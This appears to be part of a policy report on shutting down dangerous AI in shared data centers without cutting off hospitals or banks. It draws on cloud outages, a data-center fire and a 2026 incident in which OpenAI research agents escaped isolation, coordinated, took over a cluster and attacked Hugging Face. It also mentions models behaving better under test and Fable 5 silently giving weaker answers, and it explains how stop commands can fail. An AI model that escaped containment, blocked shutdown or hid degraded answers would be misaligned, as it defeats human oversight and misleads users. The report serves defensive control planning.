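On 2 March, customers could not use the digital services of First Abu Dhabi Bank or Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank (ADCB), or phone banking at Emirates NBD or Emirates Islamic (Khan, 2026, *Phone banking and digital apps of some UAE banks disrupted*). ADCB's mobile app and contact center were down for 48 hours, according to a 4 March report (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). Its branches, cash machines, website and corporate banking kept working. The delivery and taxi app Careem and the payment companies Alaan and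 Hubpay also had problems (O'Donnell, 2026, *Banking app outages hit customers*).

It is uncertain how much of this the strikes caused, and ADCB blamed only a regional IT disruption. A source told Reuters that the AWS outages had affected some banking operations, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026). The timing is also consistent with a link to those outages, since ADCB's 48 hours began on about 2 March, when the second zone failed, rather than with the fire the day before. If a bank had prepared to lose one zone but not two, its services would have failed at about that time, although ADCB has not said this is what happened.

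### What failover saved in the Gulf

Customers who could move elsewhere fared much better than those who could not. *Dubai's data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* reports that EnterpriseAM's own news site, hosted on AWS in the UAE, was down for more than a day before a backup elsewhere took over. In Bahrain, AWS began advising customers to move after the first zone was damaged in March. Most had moved before a second zone failed in April and the whole region became unavailable.

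Those who stayed had few options. The database company MongoDB warned in *Impaired Cluster Operations* that its customers' databases on AWS in Bahrain could not run, move to another region or be restored from backup. There was no way to recover data that existed only in Bahrain. In September, AWS said that it could not restore access to the Bahrain region, or to data held only in the first UAE zone that was hit. It said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand" (AZ stands for availability zone).

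An emergency AI shutdown should be easier to recover from, because an authority can turn the power back on and the data should still be there. But a hospital needs its records during the shutdown, so it needs a working copy elsewhere, as it would in any power cut. Moving data abroad can be difficult. AWS told its UAE customers to consider regions in the United States, Europe or Asia, with the choice depending partly on rules about where their data may be stored.

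### Whether AI-only buildings would have helped

AI-only buildings would probably not have changed the outcome in March. The drones hit buildings that housed ordinary cloud services, and no account suggests that frontier AI was the target. If the AI in those buildings had been on another campus, the banks would still have lost the same two zones.

The result could be different if an attacker targeted AI. On 7 April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video that threatened technology infrastructure if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, the video showed Stargate, OpenAI's $30 billion data center project in the UAE. A strike on a site that held only AI would spare the banks' servers, and under the law of armed conflict, states should likewise keep military targets away from civilians where they can. But a strike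 on one building of a shared campus could also damage its neighbors, so protecting other servers from an attack on AI requires more distance than protecting them from an AI shutdown.

Gathering AI in a few places also makes it easier to destroy. In CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier*, Kenny Huang, who chairs the board of the Taiwan Network Information Center, argues for spreading the training of large models over several countries so that losing one site would not bring down the whole system. Scher and colleagues favor gathering chips together, partly because governments could then more easily watch them and, if necessary, disable them. The two positions are hard to reconcile because an AI system that can survive the loss of any one site can also survive a shutdown order that reaches only one site. A country that expects air attacks may reasonably prefer to spread its AI out, but it would then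 need a way to stop many sites at once.

### The fire in Daejeon

A fire at a South Korean government data center shows how shared equipment can turn a small loss into a large one. On 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which hosts systems for ministries and public agencies. Workers had been preparing to move backup batteries out of a server room. The government first reported that 647 systems had gone down, including those for mobile identity cards and post office banking, and later raised the number to 709.

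The fire destroyed only 96 systems. Operators switched off the other 551 in the initial count as a precaution, because the cooling had failed and the servers could have overheated. The deliberate shutdown therefore accounted for about 85% of the initial loss. Some important services came back within days, but only about a quarter of the 709 systems were working after two weeks, and the last took until about the end of the year. A shared drive for civil servants lost 858 terabytes of files that had no usable backup elsewhere.

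Keeping frontier AI out of the building would not have prevented any of this, since a battery caused the failure and the systems that failed belonged to the government. Separating the public services from one another would have helped more. With separate cooling for each hall, batteries in another part of the building and copies of the data in another city, operators might have lost one room instead of the whole center. The same precautions would also determine whether an authority could cut off a hall of AI servers without stopping services in the next hall.

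## Logical separation on shared systems

Cloud providers use software to separate most of their customers, who often share the same machines. Where this works, an operator can stop one customer's AI system while a hospital's records stay online in the same data hall. The separation can fail if both customers depend on another shared system, or if the AI can tamper with the software that separates them.

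### How a cloud keeps tenants apart

Every customer has an account, and an identity system checks who is making each request and whether the account allows it. AWS calls its system Identity and Access Management (IAM). Within an account, work usually runs on virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a whole computer, so one server can run several for different customers without letting them read each other's data.

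Providers also divide the network into segments, and machines in different customers' segments cannot contact each other unless both customers allow it. A customer who wants more separation can rent a dedicated cluster, whose servers run only that customer's workloads. The provider usually still manages those servers with the same control plane as the rest of its cloud.

AWS groups its data centers by location into regions, such as the one in the UAE. When AWS opened its second region, in Ireland, it considered running its regions as a single global network but decided to keep them apart, as All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018) recounts. A partition is a group of regions with its own identity system. AWS's *Partitions* calls this "a hard boundary", and credentials from one partition do not work in another.

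| Boundary | Can an operator stop it alone? | What it usually shares |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Yes, by suspending it | Servers, control plane, identity system |
| Virtual machine | Yes, with a command to the control plane | Server, control plane, identity system |
| Network segment | Only partly: its machines lose contact but keep running | Servers, cables, control plane |
| Dedicated cluster | Yes, with a command or by switching off its servers | Building, control plane, identity system |
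| Region | Yes, but other regions may lose some functions | Management of identities and internet names |
| Partition | Yes, almost completely | Sometimes billing and a few internet services |

The dedicated cluster is the smallest of these units that someone could stop with a power switch without also stopping another tenant. Accounts, virtual machines and network segments exist only in software, so stopping just one of them requires a working control plane.

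### What separate workloads still share

Engineers distinguish the control plane from the data plane, which does the work customers use. For example, the control plane starts a virtual machine and the data plane runs it. Capital One's *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS* explains that providers separate the two so that a control plane failure doesn't affect running machines. This protects a hospital's running records system, but it also lets an AI system keep running when nobody can send it a command to stop.

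Some control planes serve many regions at once. According to AWS's *Global services*, a single IAM control plane serves all AWS commercial regions. It is in the Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, along with the control plane for AWS's public name service, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses of machines. Certain tasks need central coordination. For example, no two customers in the commercial partition can give a storage folder the same name, so creating or deleting a folder in any commercial region depends on us-east-1.

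If an authority cut all power to AWS's us-east-1 region to stop an AI system there, a hospital whose records were in the Irish region could probably keep using them, because each region keeps its own working copy of the identity checks. But the hospital's administrators might be unable to change anyone's permissions or point its web address at a backup site. AWS advises customers to set up their backups in advance so that failover requires no changes through a control plane, an approach that AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* calls static stability.

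### The Amazon outage of October 2025

A fault in us-east-1 on 19 and 20 October 2025 tested these arrangements. It began in the software that maintains internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program drew up lists of addresses, and three copies of another program, in three availability zones, applied them. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new list with an old one. Another copy, which was clearing out old lists, then deleted the old list. This left the database without an address, and the software could not repair the error on its own. The three copies ran independently but edited the same records, so having three gave no protection.

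The fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers restored the addresses in less than three hours. By then, the system that manages AWS's servers had lost its registrations for many of them. It tried to register them all again, but there were so many that the attempts timed out. AWS had no established procedure for this. Customers could not reliably start new virtual machines until 1:50 p.m. the next day, and the main period of disruption ended half an hour later, about 14 and a half hours after it began.

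Machines already running stayed healthy, but many services in the region did not. People who phoned call centers that used Amazon Connect heard busy tones or silence. The messaging app Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

Some of the failures spread to regions where the database was working normally:

- For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to the management website for other regions.
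- Over roughly the same period, customers of Redshift, a service for analyzing large amounts of data, could not run queries in any region with their IAM credentials. Redshift was looking up user groups in Northern Virginia, which AWS calls a defect. Customers who had set up separate local users had no trouble.
- Nobody could open or view a support case for almost three hours. The support system had moved to another region as planned, but it was receiving wrong information about accounts and locked out legitimate users.

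During these failures, someone trying to stop an AI system in an emergency in Frankfurt, for example, might have been unable to sign in or reach support. In Northern Virginia, the virtual machines on a server that had lost its registration could not change state until the server registered again, and registration was not complete until 5:28 a.m. A command to shut one down would probably have failed, even though the machine was running normally.

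### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google's outage on 12 June 2025 spread much faster. Google checks requests to its cloud with a system called Service Control, which runs separately in each region. On 29 May, engineers had added new code to it one region at a time, which should reveal a fault before it reaches every region. But the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, so the gradual release did not reveal the fault.

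The policy change came at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time and contained blank fields that the new code could not handle. Customers' usage limits apply across the whole cloud, so Google's database copied the change around the world "within seconds", according to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes. Service Control then crashed in every region because all the regions received the same bad data, even though they had separate software and databases.

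Google had built a "red button" to turn off the new policy check, according to the copy of its report that Ventrata posted, but recovery was not immediate. TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* reproduces Google's first account, which gives a duration of three hours. Most regions recovered within two hours, but an overloaded database delayed recovery in us-central1. Cyber Security News' *Google Massive Cloud Outage Linked to API Management System* reports up to seven hours of disruption, possibly because some products took longer to recover fully.

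The Google Cloud outage disrupted Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar, Spotify and some Cloudflare services, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. As in the Amazon outage, machines that were already running mostly kept going. BTW Media's *One policy, every region* notes that customers had trouble when they needed something new from the control plane, such as another machine, a changed setting or a failover.

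A command to stop a virtual machine is also a request to the control plane, so in both outages a running AI system could have continued while the narrowest way to stop it was unreliable. The same would be true if an authority shut down a control plane to stop an AI system that depended on it. The AI system would probably keep running, while hospitals and banks on the same cloud would lose the ability to start new machines or move to backups.

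The speed with which Google's bad data spread could be useful in an emergency. A provider that can change a rule everywhere within seconds can block a dangerous customer just as quickly. If each region had entirely separate rules, the provider would have to block the customer one region at a time, and an AI system might move between regions in the meantime.

### Government partitions

AWS GovCloud, which serves US government agencies and their contractors, shows how far a provider can take separation. AWS physically isolates GovCloud's two regions from all others and gives them their own network, credentials and sign-in system. Only vetted US citizens can administer them. GovCloud is its own partition, and AWS says that the failure of a control plane serving one whole partition does not affect the others.

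Each GovCloud account is still linked to a companion account in the commercial partition, and the customer can never unlink the two. According to AWS, the companion account handles billing, holds the customer's contact details and can be used to recover access to the GovCloud account. An operator who suspended a commercial account to stop a rogue AI agent could therefore leave a government agency without its usual way to recover access to its GovCloud account.

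AWS also uses its commercial partition to run some internet-facing services for all its partitions, including its public DNS service and its content delivery network. If the control planes of these services failed, a government website that relied on them should stay up, but its administrators might be unable to change where its domain name points.

The company's European Sovereign Cloud is a newer partition with fewer links of this kind. It has its own billing and identity systems, according to Help Net Security's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud puts data, operations, and oversight inside the EU*. It also uses European internet domains, and a dedicated European provider issues the digital certificates that prove its machines are genuine.

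This duplication costs money and does not remove flaws in the software. Cloud Security Alliance's *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud* describes a partition as a complete version of the AWS software running on its own hardware in its own data centers. Each copy can contain the same flaws. After the October outage, AWS switched off the faulty address software worldwide, not only in Northern Virginia, until it could fix the flaw. Partitions prevent one accident from spreading, but an attacker who finds a flaw in one partition can try it in another.

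### When the target is a capable AI system

The 2025 outages were accidents, whereas a capable AI system might work around the boundaries meant to contain it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face isolated from one another, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents communicated. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

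OpenAI had already made one narrow stop on 5 July, after the agents' activity caused an outage. It took the affected internal service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It let the tests resume on 7 July, and the agents were communicating again by 8 July.

The attack on Hugging Face wound down before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process ended their runs, but could not identify it. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Among the shutdown levels, this lockout was a stop by account, carried out by the victim.

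OpenAI received an alert about activity on its own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI stopped the test runs, blocked network access for the research environment and began rebuilding a cluster that the agents had compromised. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving the family of research models responsible for most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference related to the main model. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

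The episode therefore ended ten days after the alert, when OpenAI withdrew the whole model. OpenAI did not report having to close a building or cut its power. Customers kept their services throughout, and they lost nothing when the model was withdrawn because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release (OpenAI, 2026).

The case is evidence against relying on logical separation alone. The agents had gained full administrator access to a research cluster, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Anyone with that access can usually start and stop jobs and create accounts, so operators could no longer assume that their commands would work or that the cluster's records were accurate. OpenAI now advises companies to expect models to attack the systems that control them, and to use several independent safeguards.

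But the agents did not defeat every boundary. They took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud platform, but Modal says that the isolation between its customers held. OpenAI had also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do, so the incident is a poor guide to how often a model would escape from a well-run commercial cloud. Even so, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and models are likely to become better at finding weaknesses.

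### When software is enough

Logical separation is enough if the operator is willing to act and the AI cannot interfere with the control plane. Most cases of misuse by a single customer probably meet both conditions, including the one in the 200 MW campus example.

The operator can make such a stop more reliable by preparing for the control plane to fail. AWS tells customers to create "break-glass" users, emergency accounts that still work when the normal sign-in system does not. Staff responsible for stopping an AI system need such accounts too, and these should not depend on the region or identity system that the AI uses. Staff should also practice using them, because backups can fail too. In October 2025, AWS's support system moved to another region as designed but then locked customers out.

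Physical separation is necessary if the AI may have administrator access to the control plane or if the operator refuses to act. In either case, the authority has to cut power or network cables, and software boundaries cannot protect other tenants who rely on the same power or cables.

Separate buildings can share a control plane, as they can share a transformer or a cooling plant. Suppose the control plane for the hospital's servers in building B of the example campus runs on machines in building A, alongside the AI. Cutting power to building A would leave the hospital's servers running, but if one then failed, nobody could start a replacement. If the AI had already taken over that control plane, it could have shut down the hospital's servers before anyone cut the power. Building B therefore needs its own control plane and identity system as well as its own power feed.

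A partition provides all of these, but AWS divides its partitions by national borders and types of customer, not by how dangerous a workload might be. A frontier AI developer and a hospital that both use AWS's ordinary commercial regions are in the same partition.

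## When the critical service uses the AI itself

If a hospital's software calls an AI model, the hospital can lose a service when an authority stops that model, even if it keeps its records in a separate building with its own power feed and control plane. The same is true of an emergency line that uses a model to transcribe calls, or a utility that uses one to diagnose faults. Separate hosting keeps their servers running, but a developer can withdraw a model from every customer, wherever those customers keep their machines.

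### One model, two users

Suppose the hospital on the 200 MW campus starts using a triage tool to help nurses decide which emergency patients to see first. The tool sends each patient's symptoms to the model in building A, which returns a suggested level of urgency. Meanwhile, another customer's agents, which run on the same machines and use the same weights, are breaking into company networks. The hospital's potential losses depend on where the fault is.

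The fault may be a misused account, either because someone stole the customer's credentials or because the customer told its agents to attack. Revoking that account removes the danger, and the triage tool keeps working.

An intruder, or the AI itself, may compromise a deployment by switching off the safeguards in one serving pool or altering the standing instructions that the pool adds to every request. Any account in that pool could then produce a harmful agent, so the operator has to stop the whole pool.

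Only a defect in the weights justifies withdrawing the model everywhere. For example, training may have produced a model that tends to attack other computers whenever it can. Every copy would have the same defect, so stopping one pool would leave the others dangerous.

| Fault | Narrowest stop that removes the danger | Effect on the triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Misused account | That account | None |
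| Compromised deployment | The serving pool | Stops, unless it uses another pool |
| Defect in the weights | The model, everywhere | Stops, unless the hospital has a substitute |

These faults can look alike at first, because the operator sees only agents breaking into networks. The operator can learn more by running a clean copy of the model on isolated machines. If the copy attacks under ordinary instructions, the weights are probably at fault. If it attacks only under the customer's instructions, the cause is misuse, although other customers may be able to use the same instructions. If it behaves well under both, somebody has probably tampered with the pool. The test takes time, and a capable model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. An official who cannot wait may have to withdraw the model first and restore it later.

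Even when the defect is in the weights, the danger depends on how the model is used. The triage tool gives a nurse an urgency level and cannot run code or reach the internet. A model with a tendency to hack would have little opportunity to do so there, so an authority could reasonably leave the tool running. But an emergency department is one of the worst places to keep running a model that deceives its users.

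### A separate pool for critical users

The triage tool can be exempted from a shutdown only if its requests go to machines that the developer can leave on. The developer would have to check in advance which users provide critical services, then give them a separate pool of servers with its own credentials and entry point. In that pool, it could also withhold the tools that let the model run code or browse the internet. The developer could then shut down the public pool while leaving the hospital's running. Someone would have to pay for machines that may stand partly idle, and attackers would have a strong reason to steal a hospital's credentials, since these would give access to the only copies of the model still running in an emergency.

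Pools on different machines can still fail together. Late on 9 June 2025, Pacific time, a scheduled operating system update on OpenAI's cloud servers restarted their network software, and many of them lost their network connection. According to OpenAI, error rates peaked at about 35% for ChatGPT and 25% for programs that call its models directly. Engineers had no emergency tool for restoring the connections quickly, and full recovery took more than 15 hours. A pool for hospitals would have failed too if its servers had taken the same update that night, so it would need its own update schedule as well as its own machines.

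An outage like this is much milder for users than a withdrawal. If a quarter of requests fail at random, a program that tries each request up to three times gets an answer more than 98% of the time, whereas every attempt fails after a withdrawal.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was offered only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government issued its 12 June order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic cut off all users because it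 could not sort them by nationality.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had read that statement and still had access at 9:01 p.m. He ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and at 9:59 p.m. the script received an error telling users to switch to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Some customers therefore had about an hour's public warning. That would have helped a hospital only if it had a substitute ready and someone on duty to switch to it.

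Buying the model through another company did not protect customers from losing access. According to the notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), AWS told its customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

Mythos 5 returned first, to a set of US organizations that the government approved on 26 June. Fable 5 followed on 1 July. Bove (2026) reported its return shortly after noon that day in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fable 5 was therefore suspended for about 18 and a half days. Customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft may have waited longer, since Anthropic promised only to restore their access as quickly as possible.

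Restoring Mythos 5 to selected organizations did roughly what a pool for critical users would do. Anthropic had chosen its Mythos 5 partners before the order, so the two-week delay probably came more from getting permission than from sorting users. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on a list of critical users beforehand, the delay might have been only hours.

The reported fault was in Fable 5's safeguards, which puts it between a compromised pool and defective weights. Every pool that served Fable 5 had the same safeguards, so closing one would not have fixed the fault, but the repair did not require new weights. Anthropic trained a better classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, and says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. If this classifier had existed on 12 June, the government could have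 asked Anthropic to block one kind of request for everyone. A triage tool would then have been unaffected unless the classifier mistook a patient's symptoms for hacking.

### Falling back to an earlier model

Anthropic's customers could use Opus 4.8 throughout the suspension. A hospital might switch its triage tool to this older model in minutes, but the model may rank patients differently, so the hospital would need to have tested it on past cases. The fallback also has to be working. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists 12 minutes of errors on the evening of the suspension, and Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists another 42 minutes on 17 June. Nobody has shown that displaced Fable 5 users caused either problem, and IsDown (2026) also lists errors in other Claude models in the days before the suspension.

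A fallback model is not a safe replacement if it has the same defect as the withdrawn model. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If that demonstration was the danger, moving users to Opus 4.8 did not remove it, and moving them to GPT-5.5 would not remove it either.

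The government could reply that it feared people who got past Fable 5's safeguards could use the underlying model's hacking abilities, which Anthropic itself describes as greater than any other model's. On that view, Opus 4.8 was a sound fallback because its hacking abilities were weaker. Anthropic says that the reported technique exposed no such abilities, and that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a great deal at stake in the dispute.

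An authority or developer would do well to run the same test on a substitute before directing hospitals to it, to check whether it reproduces the fault. This works for a fault that someone can demonstrate on demand, but less well for a hidden tendency in the weights. An earlier model from the same developer may well share that tendency, because developers often reuse data and training methods.

Staff also need to know which model is answering them. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about developing advanced AI, it originally gave deliberately weaker answers without telling the user. The newsletter aicentral reports in *Grounded* that Anthropic apologized within two days and promised to make all fallbacks visible. In a triage tool, an unannounced switch to a weaker model could lead nurses to trust it as much as the one they had tested.

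The original model may also be different when it returns. Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag harmless coding requests more often. A group called BridgeMind reran its coding tests and said that Fable 5's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9 because so many requests were going to Opus 4.8 instead. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* notes that nobody has independently verified these results. Still, a hospital would be wise to repeat its own tests before switching back.

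### A second supplier

A contract with another developer protects a hospital from a defect or an order that affects only one company. It also helps in ordinary outages, unless the suppliers fail together. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once on 3 September 2026. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, wrote that outages are common but that it was unusual for all three to fail at the same time.

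Claude began returning errors at 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and recovered by 9:16, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Grok, which SpaceXAI develops, was down for three and a half hours from 6:30, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). A routing error at OpenAI kept some users out of ChatGPT and the company's coding tool from about 7:43 to 8:17, and more errors followed. A customer with contracts at all three companies could have had trouble with all of them at the same time for at least half an hour.

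SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its data center in Memphis and apologized to its "compute partners". Anthropic is among the companies that rent capacity from SpaceXAI, and has a deal for all of the computing at a site called Colossus 1. This makes a shared cause plausible for Claude and Grok, but Anthropic has said only that it had an infrastructure problem. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) found no public confirmation that the three outages had a common cause, and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* cautions that timing alone does not establish one. A hospital choosing a second supplier should still ask whose data centers that supplier uses, because if an authority had to cut power to a building that two developers shared, both models could go down together.

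When one AI supplier stops, its customers can overwhelm the others. Some users suggested that people leaving Claude and Grok had done this to ChatGPT, though OpenAI's explanation does not support it. Suppose three suppliers of equal size each run at 80% of capacity. If one stops and its customers divide evenly between the other two, each of those would need 120% of its capacity. To absorb the loss, all three would have to run at no more than two-thirds of capacity in normal times.

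OpenAI had this problem on a small scale when one of several copies of a ChatGPT database failed. The failed copy's traffic moved to the remaining copies and overloaded them, and programs that kept retrying made it worse. OpenAI put the peak error rate at about 18%. Withdrawing a popular model could overload its competitors in the same way, so a hospital needs capacity that the second supplier has reserved for it. Opening an account in an emergency may not help much if millions of other people are doing so at the same time.

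### How much already depends on these models

There is still little evidence that critical services depend on frontier models. According to aicentral, access to the Mythos line had been limited since April to organizations that manage critical infrastructure, so the June order affected some of them. But they had the model for cyber defense, and losing it for two weeks would be more likely to delay software repairs than to stop power or water. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) shows that Duke University's IT office handled the OpenAI and Claude failures in September as an incident in its own services.

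The accounts by Xinhua, ITPro and Engadget do not mention any failure at a hospital, emergency line or utility that day. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, remarked that, surprisingly, the world had not stopped. Either few critical services relied on the models or their backups worked. A few hours on one morning are not enough to show which, and are little evidence of what would happen in a stop lasting weeks.

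Dependence on AI is probably growing. Charlie Dai of the research firm Forrester told ITPro that AI is becoming "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on". Gary Barlet of Illumio, who warned of workflows that stop overnight, also fears economic harm if officials use a kill switch too aggressively or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they have less money to spread across several models.

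### Continuity planning and manual operation

In ITPro's article on kill switches, Guccione and Barlet also recommend that an organization list where it uses AI models, which providers they come from, and what data and systems they connect to. It should then prepare a fallback for its most important processes and avoid relying on one provider where it can. Dai would add the infrastructure behind each provider to the list, which would have revealed the shared data centers before September.

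Contracts can cover some of this. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask AI vendors for the power to stop a system that misbehaves. A hospital could ask in the same contract for warning of a withdrawal, a fallback model it has tested, and reserved capacity. If the hospital can stop its own agents, other customers may also avoid a wider shutdown. But in a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% lacked a tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time.

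Such planning addresses much of Barlet's warning about sudden disruption, but if all the available models have the same defect, the hospital has to work without AI. Nurses can sort patients by hand, as they did before they had the tool, but they will be slower, and those who have trained only with the tool may lack practice. A hospital that rehearses manual triage and keeps paper forms can probably manage for a night. To manage for 18 days, as Fable 5's users would have had to without another model, it may need extra nurses on every shift.

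## Building finer shutdown into data centers in advance

Barnett and colleagues conclude that governments must develop the infrastructure for halting dangerous AI before they need it. A halt that spares other services needs even more preparation, and wiring a hall for one is cheaper while the hall is still empty. Nobody appears to have published a standard for a site built this way, but most of the parts are already used in ordinary data centers and power grids. The 200 MW campus from the earlier examples can illustrate how they fit together.

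### Knowing what each switch will stop

The operator first needs a record of everything that depends on each power feed, cooling loop, network entry and control plane, including the machines, the tenants who use them and the services those tenants run. On the campus, an engineer should be able to look up a breaker in building A and see that it feeds part of the inference pool and that the pumps cooling building B do not depend on it.

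Keeping this record current is harder than making it. An operator can refuse to power up a new rack until someone has added it to the record, and can check the record against the equipment in the hall every few months. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to periodic inspections of this kind. A colocation landlord needs help from its tenants, though, and a tenant may not know what its own customers run. Contracts at every level would therefore have to require customers to report critical services.

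Grid registers will not provide this detail. PJM's new registry of large loads, due to start on 12 October 2026, requires utilities to report customers who use a lot of electricity at a single site, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. The campus would probably appear there as one 200 MW customer.

The operator also needs a protected list of critical services that staff may not stop without special approval. Each entry should give the service's machines and power feeds, how long the service can safely be down, where its backup runs, and whom to call at night. Someone other than the operator should decide what goes on the list, because every tenant would want to be included. Few people should see the whole list, since an attacker could use it to find out where hospitals keep their records.

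Electricity regulators face a similar question about whom to protect. PJM wanted to be able to cut off new large customers first in an emergency if they had not lined up extra power. Fox 32 Chicago reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected this and left the order of disconnection to the states. Commissioner David Rosner said that data centers not serving critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. A state that adopted his rule would have to find out which data centers serve critical functions, and it would do better to ask about each hall than each site.

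Finally, every workload needs a label that tells staff how to stop it safely. Four labels might be enough for the campus:

| Label | Example | What staff do before stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A customer's coding agents | Nothing |
| Save first | A training run | Save its progress |
| Move first | The hospital's triage tool | Check that its substitute works |
| Keep running | The hospital's records | Get approval from a named official |

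These labels are meant to protect bystanders. If the training run is itself the danger, waiting for it to save gives it more time to do harm, so a shutdown order must be able to override the label. Customers may also claim more protection than their work needs. The operator can discourage this by charging for protection, or by asking anyone who chooses "move first" to demonstrate the move.

### Zones, control paths and genuine orders

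A power zone is a group of racks that staff can disconnect without affecting the rest of the building. Its switch has to sit between the racks and the batteries, or backup power will keep the machines running. Many servers have two power supplies on different feeds, so staff must be able to cut both feeds.

A practical shutdown zone could be the equipment served by one battery unit. If each unit serves between 2 and 5 MW, the 50 MW inference pool would span 10 to 25 zones. With a switch for each zone, the operator could cut off the customer whose agents use 5 MW by opening one to three switches. This works only if all the agents run in those zones, but cloud software usually places work wherever there is room. The operator would have to keep the agents together, which wastes some capacity and allows one fault to stop all of them. That is probably worth doing only for customers whose agents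 have unusually dangerous abilities. For other customers, the operator can close the account and, if that fails, shut down the whole pool.

Each zone also needs a network cutoff switch, which should disconnect it from the rest of the campus as well as the internet. If it cut only the internet connection, agents in building A could still reach the hospital's servers in building B over the campus's cables.

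The commands that operate these switches should travel over a control path that the AI cannot reach, with its own cables, batteries and accounts. OpenAI's agents, for example, might have been able to block a stop command sent through their research cluster's software. A breaker that someone opens by hand in a locked room is harder to tamper with. AI chips that enforce limits themselves could one day provide another path, but no working prototypes exist yet, according to Barnett and colleagues.

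Staff must also be able to tell a genuine order from a fake. A digital signature shows who issued the order and that nobody has changed it since. A serial number and an expiry time keep an attacker from reusing an old order. Because an AI system could imitate an official's voice, staff should call back on a number they already have to confirm the order. The order should specify the target and how long the stop can wait.

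### One order from receipt to confirmation

Suppose the operator has closed the customer's account, but the agents are still breaking into company networks. Investigators believe that someone has tampered with the whole inference pool, and at 2:00 a.m. an authority orders the operator to stop it within 20 minutes. With the preparations above, the night might go like this:

1. At 2:00 the duty engineer checks the order's signature and calls the authority back. A second engineer checks the order separately.
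2. At 2:05 they look up the pool and find that it fills 12 zones in building A. No service on the protected list runs there, but the hospital's triage tool sends requests to the pool.
3. They call the hospital, which switches the tool to a substitute and confirms at 2:12 that nurses are getting answers. A colleague warns the grid operator that 50 MW of demand is about to disappear.
4. At 2:13 they set the entry point to refuse all requests meant for the pool, so that the load balancer cannot send them to another pool. They turn off the software that replaces stopped copies, then command every copy to stop.
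5. At 2:15 the electricity meters show that ten zones have gone idle but two are still drawing full power. The engineers disconnect those two from the network and open the switches between their batteries and racks.
6. By 2:18 the two zones are dead and no traffic is leaving the other ten. The engineers check that the hospital's records and triage tool are working, and at 2:20 they send the authority a signed confirmation with the meter readings.

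The meters matter because someone who had tampered with the pool could also make its software report that every copy had stopped. They show only what happened on these machines, so investigators would still have to look for copies elsewhere. If the authority could not wait for the hospital, the engineers could disconnect the pool from the network at 2:05, and the nurses would sort patients by hand until the substitute was ready.

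Restarting should require a separate decision. The switches stay locked open until the authority withdraws its order. The engineers then copy the disks for investigators, reinstall the software from clean copies and issue new credentials. They start one zone and watch it before adding the others, at a pace they have agreed with the grid operator.

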